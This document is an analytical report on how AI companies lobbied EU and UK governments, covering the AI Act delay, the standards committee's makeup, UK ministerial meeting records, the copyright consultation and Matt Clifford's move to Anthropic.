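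European companies wanted a delay too. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission had also been promising to cut regulation since Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, warned in a 2024 report that Europe was losing ground economically. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates, points to the language of "simplification" and "competitiveness" around the Omnibus. The Commission could have taken that agenda from Draghi without any influence from Google or Meta.

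The strongest rival explanation is that the standards weren't ready. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives this as part of the reason for the postponement. Without standards, a company would have to work out for itself what the Act means by, for example, an "acceptable" level of risk. The Commission might well have postponed the duties even if nobody had lobbied it.

Late standards can't explain everything in the proposal, though. A company doesn't need a technical standard to enter its system in a database, so the deletion of the registration duty is better evidence of industry influence than the delay, even though the delay matters more. The Commission may still have proposed the deletion to cut paperwork.

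The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, also objected that the Commission had proposed substantive changes in the Digital Omnibus without properly assessing their effects. *Ombudsman finds maladministration in how Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals* reports that the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found shortcomings in how the Commission prepared other proposals, on corporate sustainability, farm policy and migrant smuggling. The sustainability proposal was part of an earlier package called Omnibus I. The finding doesn't cover the Digital Omnibus, but it makes it more plausible that the Commission failed to prepare that package properly too.

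### The committee that writes the standards

The AI Act's standards come from a committee called JTC 21. Two private European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set it up in June 2021, and the Commission formally asked them for AI standards in May 2023. If the Commission approves a finished standard and publishes a reference to it, regulators presume that a company following the standard complies with the requirements it covers in the Act. The experts on the committee therefore help decide what the law requires in practice, although they hold no public office.

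Companies' share of these seats is uncertain because CEN and CENELEC don't publish a membership list. The best-known figure is 55%, from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025). Its researchers searched mainly on LinkedIn for people who said they worked on JTC 21 or whom others described as doing so.

| Background | People found | Share of 143 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
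| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The 55% combines companies and consultancies. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to suspect bias in who mentions the committee online, but consultants sell their expertise, so they have more reason than civil servants to advertise it. The Commission told the Observatory that over 200 experts took part. If there were exactly 200, the search missed 57, and the true share for companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% (78 / 200) to 68% (135 / 200).

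In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that industry still made up the majority of the committee. In February 2026, however, it told the Ombudsman that it held no official statistics and that in a March 2025 committee questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. Both statements could be right if consultants counted as independents. In Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, moving consultancies out of the industry group cuts industry's share from 55% to 38%. Outsiders can't check how consultants were counted, because the questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login.

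Membership is also a crude measure of power on the committee. Working group members draft the text, but national standards bodies vote on it. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has an office. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had seen people from seven countries support similar views, then realised they all had the same line manager. A Microsoft employee led the Irish delegation, and Microsoft co-hosted a plenary meeting at its Dublin office in February 2024. However, an association of small businesses chairs the working group on risk and quality management, and trade unions and consumer groups take part with EU funding but cannot vote.

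The frontier developers' direct presence on the committee looks small. Corporate Europe Observatory found four current Microsoft employees and at least one from Google, and more than half of the company representatives worked for European firms. This makes sense because the standards cover high-risk systems, while the duties for general-purpose models rely on the code of practice for now.

### Whether industry caused the delay

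A company with a seat on such a committee can benefit even if it doesn't influence the text of the standards, because slow work on them strengthens the case for postponing the law. Under the Commission's proposal, each month of delay in the committee would have automatically postponed companies' duties by a month, up to the final dates. The fixed dates removed that incentive, but they also gave companies the longest delay the Commission had offered.

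The best evidence that industry slowed the committee is a dispute that delayed the start of work on quality management by over a year. Large American technology companies wanted to reuse an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, according to an expert who sat on both the European and the international committees. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also the editor for the European work on quality management. Other experts objected that the standard covered how an organisation runs itself, whereas the AI Act regulates products. The Commission agreed with them, because the standard deals with risks to the organisation and the Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights.

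Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that large companies deliberately delayed the work to keep standard-setting at the international level, where they are stronger. But a company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 would want Europe to adopt it even without wanting a delay, and accepting it immediately would have been fastest. Those who resisted it had good reasons, but the dispute lasted as long as it did because neither side changed its position.

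The committee also had to turn fundamental rights into technical requirements, which no European standards committee had done for a law before. The Commission issued its standards request before the Act was final and had to revise the request in 2025. Officials who reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 affected one of about ten subjects. Industry clearly gained from the delay and probably caused part of it, but nobody has shown that it did so deliberately.

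The working groups' minutes would help settle this, since they should record who raised each objection and how long it took to resolve, but the public can't see them. The European Commission argues that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also rejects applying the rules for its own expert groups, because their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude every company that makes AI systems. That objection to the ban is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to publishing members' employers.

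Corporate Europe Observatory complained to Ombudsman Anjinho, who wrote in April 2026 that important transparency issues remained, including access to minutes and the committee's membership (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). On 27 November, Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

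### Moves between EU institutions and technology companies

EU officials who leave must tell their institution about any new job they take in the following two years. If the job is related to their work in their last three years of service and could conflict with the institution's interests, the institution can forbid it or set conditions. Senior officials generally may not lobby their former colleagues for 12 months on matters they handled in those last three years. Former commissioners may not lobby the Commission on their old portfolio for two years, or three years for a former president.

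Neelie Kroes, the digital commissioner, left office in 2014 and joined Uber's advisory board in 2016, after the cooling-off period, then 18 months, had ended. Leaked company documents published in 2022 suggested that she had already been helping Uber informally. Kroes denied having any formal or paid role there before the period ended. If the documents are right, her relationship with Uber began earlier than the official record of the move shows.

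Nick Clegg, whose case for open models appeared in Meta's lobbying on the US Action Plan, worked for the Commission in the 1990s and was a member of the European Parliament until 2004. He joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2018. No plausible cooling-off period would have covered the 14-year gap, and his time as Britain's deputy prime minister was probably more valuable to the company than his EU experience.

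Aura Salla left the Commission in 2020 to run Facebook's EU affairs office and entered the European Parliament in 2024. Members must declare the jobs they held in the three years before taking office, but no cooling-off period stops former lobbyists from working on laws that affect their old employers. Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara, not Salla, led Parliament's work on the AI part of the Omnibus. The data protection part deserves closer attention in Salla's case, because Meta's advertising business depends on personal data and the high-risk AI rules affect it much less.

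People can also advise the Commission while keeping business interests. Four civil society organisations complained to the European Ombudsman about an alleged conflict of interest in the Commission's choice of a special envoy for industrial AI. The Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026) concerns whether the Commission followed its rules on staff and special advisers. The allegation doesn't establish that the envoy changed any policy.

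### How much influence the companies had

The technology industry had far more money for lobbying than its critics. Its yearly spending in Brussels rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, according to the watchdogs' analysis of the EU register, reported in Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). These totals cover every digital subject, so the Omnibus accounts for only part of them. The watchdogs also write that Meta met far-right members of parliament 38 times in the current term and once in the previous one. Some of that increase may come from better disclosure, because most members didn't have to publish their meetings until November 2023, near the end of the previous term.

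The requests were made in writing before the proposal, and policy moved towards them after the Commission had publicly ruled out a pause. For the delay, N (the result without the companies' efforts) is probably not far from the final law, because the standards would have been late anyway and European manufacturers also wanted more time. The companies may have made the delay longer. They probably had more influence on the database, where the Commission had less need to act but proposed the specific deletion that Dot Europe wanted. Internal Commission drafts from July to November 2025 would show when each change entered the text and which officials asked for it.

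The industry failed to win a pause of the whole AI Act, and the push to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management also failed. In July 2026 industry was complaining that deregulation was too slow, while digital rights groups said it went too far (Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*). Raposo judged the changes to the Act "more cosmetic than real".

Companies' interests also differed. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl acknowledge that insurers, rather than large technology companies, seem to have been decisive in the proposal to loosen the GDPR's limits on automated decisions. Late standards are hardest on small firms, which can't afford lawyers to interpret the AI Act, while a multinational's compliance staff can manage without the standards. A small company that asked for more time in 2025 may therefore have been dealing with a delay that larger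 companies helped to cause.

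## UK ministers' meetings with AI companies

The UK's lobbying register, unlike the EU's, leaves out companies' own staff, so the best public record of AI companies' dealings with the British government is the list of meetings each department publishes.

### What the lists contain

Every quarter, each department publishes separate lists of its ministers' and its most senior officials' meetings with outsiders. Each entry gives the date, the purpose and the people or organisations present. Until July 2026, the most useful lists for AI came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Peter Kyle ran the department from July 2024 until September 2025, when Liz Kendall took over.

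The stated purpose of a meeting is usually a single line. Transparency International UK, a campaign group, found that these descriptions averaged 11 words in the second half of 2025. Entries in Scotland's lobbying register, which lobbyists write themselves, averaged 118 words. The full description of Kyle's meeting with Anthropic on 30 July 2025 is "Meeting to discuss AI."

Even a longer description can omit important details of a meeting. In September 2024, Kyle and the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, held an "introductory meeting" with Amazon Web Services about technology, competition and online safety. *Revealed*, a Democracy for Sale investigation based on freedom of information requests, was published with a government note of the meeting. According to the note, the company's head asked about the competition regulator, which was then investigating Amazon, and Kyle described himself as the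 "sector's champion" and said he "would advocate" for the company.

The lists also come out months after the meetings they cover. DSIT (2025) last updated its list for July to September 2025 on 16 December, five and a half months after the first meetings. Transparency International UK says that the government met its own deadlines throughout 2025 but calls those deadlines generous.

Some entries are plainly wrong. In its list for January to March 2025, DSIT (2025) records that Chris Bryant, a junior minister, met a group of privacy and consumer organisations to discuss the UK Space Agency. In the next list, DSIT (2025) dates one of Bryant's meetings to June 2023, when his party was in opposition. Four of his meetings appear twice in the list after that, so simply counting rows will give the wrong total.

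Spotlight on Corruption's *Lobbying review* (2026) points out that the lists leave out WhatsApp conversations and chance meetings at party conferences. They also omit most civil servants' meetings. Special advisers, the political appointees who work closely with ministers, have to declare only their meetings with media executives. Eastern Eye's *Starmer adviser Varun Chandra met US tech firms in private talks*, citing a Guardian investigation, reports that Chandra, chief business adviser to the then prime minister, Keir Starmer, held 16 private meetings with six large American technology companies in a year. They discussed AI regulation and approvals for data centres, and Chandra didn't have to declare the meetings. His name does appear in DSIT's list for April to June 2025, because he joined an AI roundtable that Kyle also attended.

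### Why the lobbying register misses AI companies

A 2014 law created the UK's lobbying register. According to the Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists' *Summary of investigation*, a person or firm has to register if they are registered for VAT (a sales tax) and contact a minister or the civil servant in charge of a department for a paying client. An OpenAI employee who phones a minister is speaking for an employer, not a client, so neither the employee nor OpenAI has to register. If OpenAI paid a consultancy to make the same call, the consultancy would have to register and name OpenAI as a client. If the consultancy only told OpenAI's staff whom to call and what to say, it would not have contacted a minister itself, so the call would not appear in the register.

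Transparency International UK compared the register with departments' meeting lists from 2020 and found that at most 4% of the lobbyists in the lists had registered. Critics often cite 4% as the register's coverage, but the group calls the result inconclusive because the two sets of records are so hard to match. The problem is the law's scope rather than disobedience. Harry Rich (2025) reported in *Message from Harry Rich*, written at the end of his term as registrar, that the overwhelming majority of professional lobbying firms comply fully.

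Reform came closer in 2026. In March, Starmer asked the Ethics and Integrity Commission, an official watchdog, to review the rules after a scandal over Peter Mandelson, his ambassador to Washington. The commission reported on 9 July. According to Spotlight on Corruption's *The lobbying review* (2026), it recommended:

- making companies' own lobbyists register;
- publishing meetings every month on a single website, alongside lobbyists' own reports;
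- including all special advisers' meetings, informal meetings and messages on services such as WhatsApp;
- raising the maximum fine from £7,500, perhaps to £75,000.

Baroness Hayter, a Labour peer, had introduced a bill in June to add companies' own lobbyists to the register (UK Parliament's *Lobbying Transparency (In-house Lobbyists) Bill [HL]* (2026)). But the 2014 rules still applied when Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister later in July, and Burnham had to decide what to do with the review.

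Burnham also made the records harder to follow. He abolished DSIT and split its work among three departments, with AI strategy going to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Anyone comparing AI companies' access before and after July 2026 will have to combine several departments' lists, and a fall in one department's meetings may mean only that another department now holds them.

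### How journalists count the meetings

The best-known total is Democracy for Sale's 161 meetings between the government and the technology industry from July to December 2024, about six a week. It has three parts:

- 90 meetings between ministers and Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta or Microsoft;
- 47 meetings between those five companies and senior officials at DSIT and the Cabinet Office;
- 24 meetings between ministers and two lobby groups, techUK and the Startup Coalition.

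OpenAI and Anthropic aren't among the five companies, and the meetings could be about any subject, such as online safety or cloud contracts. The total is therefore good evidence of large technology companies' access to the government as a whole, but much weaker evidence of frontier developers' access on AI strategy.

Other journalists counted only Kyle's meetings. The Guardian's *Minister accused over surge in meetings with US big tech firms* (Stacey and Milmo, 2025) found that he had met people close to or representing the tech sector 28 times in six months. This was nearly 70% more often than his predecessor, Michelle Donelan, which implies about 17 meetings for her. Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025) counted 15 meetings between January and March 2025, up from ten in the previous quarter. It covered fewer companies than the Guardian did, but included OpenAI,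 Anthropic and Nvidia.

DSIT's list for January to March 2025 has 69 entries for Kyle. Eleven (16%) are meetings with a frontier developer, counting only entries whose name or purpose identifies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI as the only organisation Kyle was meeting. Four were with Anthropic, four with Google, two with OpenAI, one with Meta and none with xAI. Adding two meetings with Amazon, one with Microsoft and one with Nvidia gives Tech.eu's total of 15.

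| Count | Period | Whose meetings | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democracy for Sale | July–December 2024 | Ministers and some senior officials, with five companies and two lobby groups | 161 |
| Stacey and Milmo | Six months | Kyle, with the technology sector | 28 |
| Tech.eu | January–March 2025 | Kyle, with seven companies | 15 |
| DSIT's list, frontier developers only | January–March 2025 | Kyle, with four companies | 11 |

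The 16% would change under other reasonable rules. Counting two group events, one of them a large roundtable in March with people from Google and Meta, would raise it to 19%, and including Microsoft as well would make it 20%. A larger problem is that the entries differ greatly in value, which no counting rule can fix. A private conversation with OpenAI's Sam Altman is one entry, and so is a roundtable on 10 March that Kyle attended with three MPs and 17 other people. One of Anthropic's four entries is for signing a document, and three of the eleven meetings took place on the same day in February, during an international AI summit in Paris.

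For comparison, the aircraft manufacturer Airbus has three entries to itself in the list, more than OpenAI. Ian Russell, a bereaved father who campaigns for online safety, appears twice. No entry for Kyle that quarter names a trade union.

In *Peter Kyle's speech at Google Cloud Summit London*, Kyle (2025) acknowledged meeting the sector 70% more than Donelan had and said "that is the job". He said 28 meetings in six months was about two a week, though it is closer to one. He mainly argued that the public sector spends £21 billion a year on technology and can get better prices if ministers negotiate with suppliers. He also said he met victims' families, regulators and the creative industries.

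This is a good reason for a technology minister to meet Google, but it doesn't address the complaint that other people can't get meetings. Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University, told Democracy for Sale that people in civil society found this government harder to talk to about technology than the last one. Kyle also made his case in an awkward setting, a Google event where he was announcing an agreement with the company.

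### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

The UK's plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government, came out on 13 January 2025. It aimed to expand computing capacity, create "AI growth zones" for data centres and get public services to use more AI.

DSIT's list shows a burst of meetings in the week before publication. Kyle met Anthropic, Microsoft and the chip maker AMD on 6 January, Google on 7 January, and Amazon Web Services and the data centre company Nscale on 8 January. Each was part of a "sequence of high level" meetings to discuss the plan's objectives. On 9 and 10 January a junior minister, Feryal Clark, held nine meetings about the plan: two with AI companies, two with industry lobby groups, and five with think tanks, research institutes and the Trades Union Congress. Critics of the industry were therefore able to discuss the plan, but with a less senior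 minister and even closer to publication.

These meetings probably did not change the plan's direction. A week before publication, a company might still have corrected a figure or softened a sentence, or agreed to announce an investment on launch day. The identical descriptions suggest that Kyle was briefing companies before the launch rather than asking them what the plan should contain.

The meetings may have done more to shape what happened after the plan was published. On 10 February, Kyle and Anthropic's Dario Amodei discussed an "upcoming MoU", a memorandum on how the company and the government would work together, which Kyle signed three days later. Counting only the meetings held before publication would miss this kind of benefit.

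Companies had better chances to influence the plan in 2024. On 24 July, less than three weeks after Labour took office, Kyle spent 25 minutes with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In a document that Democracy for Sale obtained, officials recorded that Hassabis agreed to act as a "sense check" from industry on the government's work on AI opportunities, legislation and safety. In August, Kyle held a roundtable with Google, Amazon Web Services, the Startup Coalition and others. Between October and December, senior DSIT officials met Google at least eight times, more often than they met any other company, according to UKTN's *DSIT officials met with Google, Anthropic to discuss AI in public services*. One of these meetings was a "chat on AI opportunities and technology in government".

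The "sense check" is the most important of these contacts because it came early and covered the plan's subject. Democracy for Sale reports that Kyle asked for it, although the passage it quotes records only that Hassabis agreed. A sense check could mean regular comments on drafts or one friendly phone call. The document doesn't include any advice Hassabis later gave, so it can't show whether officials followed it. The document is strong evidence that Hassabis had access, but it only suggests that he may have influenced the plan. To check, a researcher would need his later comments and the drafts from before and after them.

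The government is reluctant to release that kind of material. In April 2025 someone asked DSIT for papers on the August roundtable and on Kyle's early meetings with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the competition regulator. DSIT's *Response* (2025), sent eight weeks later, listed briefings for all of these meetings but no record of what anyone said at the roundtable. The department also withheld some information about AI policy, arguing that companies and officials need a "safe space" to explore ideas. That is a fair reason to protect talks about a law that ministers are still writing, but it is much less persuasive for advice on a plan that the government had published five months earlier.

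### The fight over copyright

On copyright, AI companies faced opponents who were well organised and often famous. The government opened a consultation in December 2024 on whether developers should need permission to train models on copyrighted work. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sets out the four options:

- Option 0: leave the law alone;
- Option 1: require a licence in all cases;
- Option 2: let developers use copyrighted work without permission;
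- Option 3: let developers use it unless the owner opts out, with rules on transparency.

The government preferred Option 3, a move towards the more flexible law that technology companies had lobbied for, although Option 2 would have suited AI developers even better. Musicians including Elton John, Paul McCartney and Kate Bush condemned the proposal, and many critics called it theft.

Meeting counts would have predicted a different proposal. In a House of Lords answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the government estimated how often officials had met each side about AI and copyright.

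| Officials' meetings on AI and copyright | Creative industries | AI companies | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October–November 2024 | 20 | 9 | 4 |
| December 2024 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| January–February 2025 | 17 | 20 | 11 |

In the two months before the consultation opened, the creative industries had more than twice as many meetings as AI companies, but the government then backed an option the creative industries strongly opposed. They may have asked for meetings because they expected this decision. Officials may also have used the meetings to explain a decision ministers had already made.

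Ministers gave the two sides similar access on this subject. Clark met about 20 creative organisations on 4 February 2025 and a group that included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft the next day. Kyle met creative industry representatives in March, newspaper publishers in early April and Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA later that month. Between July and September, he and then Kendall held three large sessions with both sides, together with the culture secretary. The creative industries also had their own department, DCMS, whose meetings a researcher would miss by looking only at DSIT. Its list for April to June 2025 includes meetings with Netflix and the Creative Industries Council about the government's plans for their sector (DCMS, 2025).

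AI companies had other opportunities to raise copyright with ministers. Kyle met OpenAI twice in April 2025 to discuss public services and possible collaboration, but it is not publicly known whether they also discussed copyright.

The government soon began to retreat. Kyle said he was "really open minded" (LBC's *Tech Secretary will not be ‘forced’ to choose one side*). He later said he had "mistakenly" called the opt-out his preferred option (LBC's *Minister says AI ‘does lie’ but defends Government amid copyright row*). The House of Lords repeatedly sent a data bill back to the Commons with changes on AI and copyright. To get the bill passed, ministers promised to publish a report on copyright and an assessment of the four options' economic effects by 18 March 2026 (Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal*, 2026).

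The consultation drew more than 11,500 responses, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, and they overwhelmingly supported licensing (Birketts' *Copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026)). In its report, the government said that a broad exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". It attributed this to strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence and rapid changes in the AI sector and abroad, and it didn't choose another option.

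The creative industries stopped a change they opposed, but they haven't obtained the licensing law they wanted or a legal duty on developers to disclose their training data. Edward Phelan petitioned for such a duty in *Protect creators' rights*, and ministers replied in August 2026 that they would look at "best practice" as part of a review. A consultation on digital replicas, which imitate a real person's voice or appearance, was promised for the summer but still hadn't opened by 13 October. That day Caroline Dinenage, the chair of the culture committee, wrote to ask a minister which department was now responsible for AI and copyright (House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026)).

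Keeping the existing copyright law burdens AI companies less than it might seem. A commentator quoted in Mondaq's *UK government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed* notes that developers can train models anywhere, so British rules may just move training abroad.

### Did the meetings change policy?

Access to Kyle on the Action Plan was unequal, at least in the plan's final week. Access is also unequal outside AI. Under the previous government, corporations accounted for 92% of meetings at the Department for Business and Trade and civil society for 2%, according to Spotlight on Corruption. On copyright, the records show no clear advantage for AI companies, but they leave out a lot, as Chandra's undeclared meetings show. Kendall appointed a special adviser who had argued that large AI companies would in practice never have to compensate creators, according to Complete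 Music Update (2025). The lists wouldn't include that adviser's meetings with AI companies either.

The Action Plan fails the next two checks because the necessary documents are unavailable. For the American plan, the government openly requested comments and published the responses. The British meeting lists give the subjects discussed but not what the companies asked for. Outsiders also have no 2024 draft to compare with the final text, so they cannot tell how many recommendations, if any, Hassabis changed.

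The strongest rival cause is Labour's own programme. James Ball (2026) recalls in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Starmer made economic growth his main aim and repeatedly said it would depend partly on AI. Labour's 2024 manifesto had already promised to remove planning barriers to data centres. This puts N in the earlier formula, the plan that would have appeared without the companies' efforts, fairly close to the actual plan. But the companies may have helped to form Labour's programme before the election. In September 2024, Kyle reminded Amazon of his dealings with the company while in opposition, including a visit to its home city, Seattle. Departments' lists cover only ministers and officials, so they omit lobbying of an opposition party, even one about to win power.

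Copyright is much easier to test, because the government stated a preference in December 2024 and withdrew it in March 2026. The change moved policy away from the AI companies' position. The creative industries' campaign is the most likely cause, since the government cited the response to its consultation and the Lords had forced it to reconsider. Kyle's replacement by Kendall and the shortage of economic evidence probably made the withdrawal easier. The campaign also had powerful members, since it included large media companies as well as individual artists, and Kyle met News UK's chief operating officer privately in June 2025.

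The technology companies also had differing interests. Clark's meeting on 5 February 2025 included Human Native AI, which ran a marketplace for licensing content to AI developers, and Spawning AI, which made tools for opting out of AI training. A strict licensing law would have brought customers to Human Native AI, while the government's opt-out would have brought them to Spawning AI. RELX, which publishes scientific journals and sells AI tools based on them, had reasons to be on both sides.

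## Matt Clifford's move from the UK government to Anthropic

The UK's published meeting lists cover ministers and senior officials. Matt Clifford, who wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, was neither, so departments didn't have to list the people he met while writing it. The public records about him are mainly his terms of appointment, part of his list of investments, and letters between a minister and an MP about his move to Anthropic in September 2026.

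### Clifford's government posts

Clifford co-founded the venture capital firm Entrepreneur First. In July 2022 he became the first chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* lists most of his other posts.

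| Dates | Post |
| --- | --- |
| July 2022 to November 2026 | Chair of ARIA (resigned in September, with two months' transition) |
| August to November 2023 | Rishi Sunak's representative to the AI Safety Summit |
| From November 2023 | Member of the AI Safety Institute's advisory board |
| July to September 2024 | Lead reviewer for the AI Opportunities Action Plan |
| January to July 2025 | Keir Starmer's AI Opportunities Adviser |
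| From September 2026 | Managing director of international affairs, Anthropic |

Starmer accepted all 50 of the plan's recommendations, according to TechMarketView's *AI adviser Matt Clifford steps down from government role* (2025). Clifford therefore almost certainly influenced British policy, but this doesn't show that Anthropic had any influence through him. Ministers also had chances to steer the plan. When an MP asked whether DSIT had edited it, a minister called it an independent report but added that Clifford had regularly updated ministers before submitting it (Parallel Parliament).

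Official records conflict on when Clifford stopped advising Starmer. In June 2025 Downing Street confirmed that he would leave at the end of July for family reasons, according to Health Tech World's *UK AI adviser to step down after six months* (2025). But *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (Murray, 2025), a minister's answer to Parliament that December, still listed the post as current, as did ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) in January. The lists were probably out of date, but the date he left matters because restrictions on former advisers usually run from that day.

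### His investments

DSIT's published declaration lists about 40 companies in which Clifford held shares directly, none of them a frontier developer. The department first published it in October 2024, five weeks after his post as lead reviewer officially ended, and only because of a freedom of information request. The requester also asked how many potential conflicts officials had found, and DSIT replied that it held no total.

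The declaration omitted many of Clifford's interests. Democracy for Sale later obtained a fuller list of nearly 500, including 449 technology companies in which Entrepreneur First held stakes. It also reported, in *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt*, that Clifford had joined the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, a £40 million fund that invests in AI, a month before he started on the plan. Clifford said the role was unpaid and that he had attended no meetings. He had apparently told DSIT about both the Entrepreneur First stakes and the Hakluyt role, so the decision not to publish them was the department's.

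For the adviser's job in 2025, Clifford agreed to:

- make no new investments in AI companies, and leave existing holdings alone unless DSIT's top civil servant gave permission;
- stand aside from public procurement decisions and from matters in which he had a financial interest;
- try to sell his stake in the AI company Faculty, at no more than its price when he signed the agreement;
- give Entrepreneur First no investment advice during the job and for ten weeks afterwards.

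The price limit was a sensible precaution, because it stopped him profiting if his own advice made Faculty more valuable. He had sold the whole stake by February 2025. But these terms cover only investments and don't restrict which company he could work for after leaving. The ten weeks ended in October 2025 if he left in July, or in March 2026 if the post ran its full term, both well before he joined Anthropic.

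### How the government handled the conflict

According to a letter from the science minister to the Commons science committee (McDonald, 2026), officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford intended to join Anthropic. In August they agreed that he could stay as chair of ARIA if he stood aside from decisions that could benefit Anthropic and didn't use what he learned at ARIA to help the company. The acting head of the new department approved the arrangement.

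Clifford's move became public on 2 September. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* reported that he would lead the company's work with governments outside North America, as part of a policy team of 70. He wrote that people everywhere want "real agency" over how AI is used in their societies and that Anthropic takes this seriously. *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the company defended his plan to stay on as ARIA's chair by pointing out that the agency's executives, not its chair, decide on purchases and on spending within programmes.

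Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, wrote to the AI minister that the arrangement created "a clear conflict of interest". In the letter, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked:

- how the government had protected confidence in ARIA's independence;
- what assessment officials had made before letting Clifford stay;
- what would stop commercially valuable information from leaving ARIA;
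- whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal.

Clifford decided to resign on 6 September and announced it the next day, saying he didn't want his new job to become "a distraction" from ARIA's work (Times Higher Education). According to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026), the Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Clifford insisted that nobody had asked him to go, though both accounts could be true.

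Clifford agreed to stay as ARIA's chair until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, under tighter conditions. He now had to stand aside from any decision that could shape the wider AI sector to Anthropic's disproportionate benefit, even if it didn't involve the company. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic, and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. Those reports should show how often he stood aside. The conditions covered only the transition, so they did not restrict his work for Anthropic after 6 November.

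The August arrangement looks too narrow in hindsight. A decision to fund research on AI chips or safety testing, for example, could help Anthropic without mentioning it. But ARIA funds so much AI research that a chair who stood aside from everything that might matter to a frontier developer couldn't do much of the job. This supports Onwurah's view that recusal was the wrong remedy. McDonald didn't answer her question whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal, though he asked officials to consider how the department could manage conflicts better. Clifford also completed his first full term as chair in August, which would have been a natural time to replace him.

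### The rules on jobs after office

Britain's Business Appointment Rules are meant to prevent officials from favouring a company because they hope to work there, former officials from exploiting their contacts or sensitive information, and employers from gaining an improper advantage from what former officials know. The *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* cover civil servants and special advisers, and the *Business Appointment Rules for ministers* are similar. For two years after leaving, former ministers and the most senior officials must seek advice on any new job and normally can't lobby the government. Cabinet ministers normally have to wait three months before starting a new job.

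Until October 2025 this advice came from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA). It could recommend a delay of up to two years, limit what the person did in the new job, or call the job unsuitable. It could not fine anyone. If people broke the rules or ignored its advice, ACOBA published that fact (former chair Pickles, in *ACOBA's correspondence to all departing ministers*).

ACOBA closed on 13 October 2025. Thomas-Symonds (2025), a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament that the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards would take over cases involving former ministers, and that the Civil Service Commission would handle those involving senior officials and special advisers. The new system still uses lobbying bans. For instance, the Civil Service Commission's *Advice Letter Michael Potter Advisory Board Member UKAI* (2026) records that a former civil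 servant joining the advisory board of an AI trade body would comply with a lobbying ban. ACOBA's last chair, Isabel Doverty, warned that moving its work elsewhere was not enough (Markson, 2025, *The end of Acoba*).

Neither system appears to have covered Clifford. Clark (2025) confirmed to Parliament in *Matt Clifford* that Clifford was a direct ministerial appointee, and the Cabinet Office's *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (2026) states that such appointees "are not civil servants". He was unpaid, but a paid appointee would have the same status. The guidance's model terms require appointees to keep official information confidential after they leave but set no limits on later jobs. Ministers have used the same route to appoint AI ambassadors and a "Sovereign AI Champion".

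If Clifford had been a senior special adviser, he would have needed approval for the Anthropic job. The usual ban would also have stopped him from lobbying the British government for the company until the end of July 2027. One argument for exempting people like him is that he advised Starmer one day a week without pay, and experts might refuse such work if it restricted their careers for two years. But he also wrote a national strategy that the prime minister accepted in full, which few special advisers ever do.

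### Sunak, Booth-Smith and Osborne

ACOBA's decisions on two of Clifford's new colleagues suggest what conditions he might have faced.

| Person | Left government | New job | Main published limits on the job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's chief of staff | May 2024 | Anthropic, May 2025 | No engagement with the UK government until May 2026 |
| Rishi Sunak, prime minister | July 2024 | Anthropic and Microsoft, October 2025 | Advice on strategy, economics and geopolitics only, and no approaches to the UK government, until July 2026 |
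| Matt Clifford, adviser to Starmer | July 2025 | Anthropic, September 2026 | Conditions linked to ARIA, until November 2026 |
| George Osborne, chancellor | 2016 | OpenAI, January 2026 | None: the two-year period had ended |

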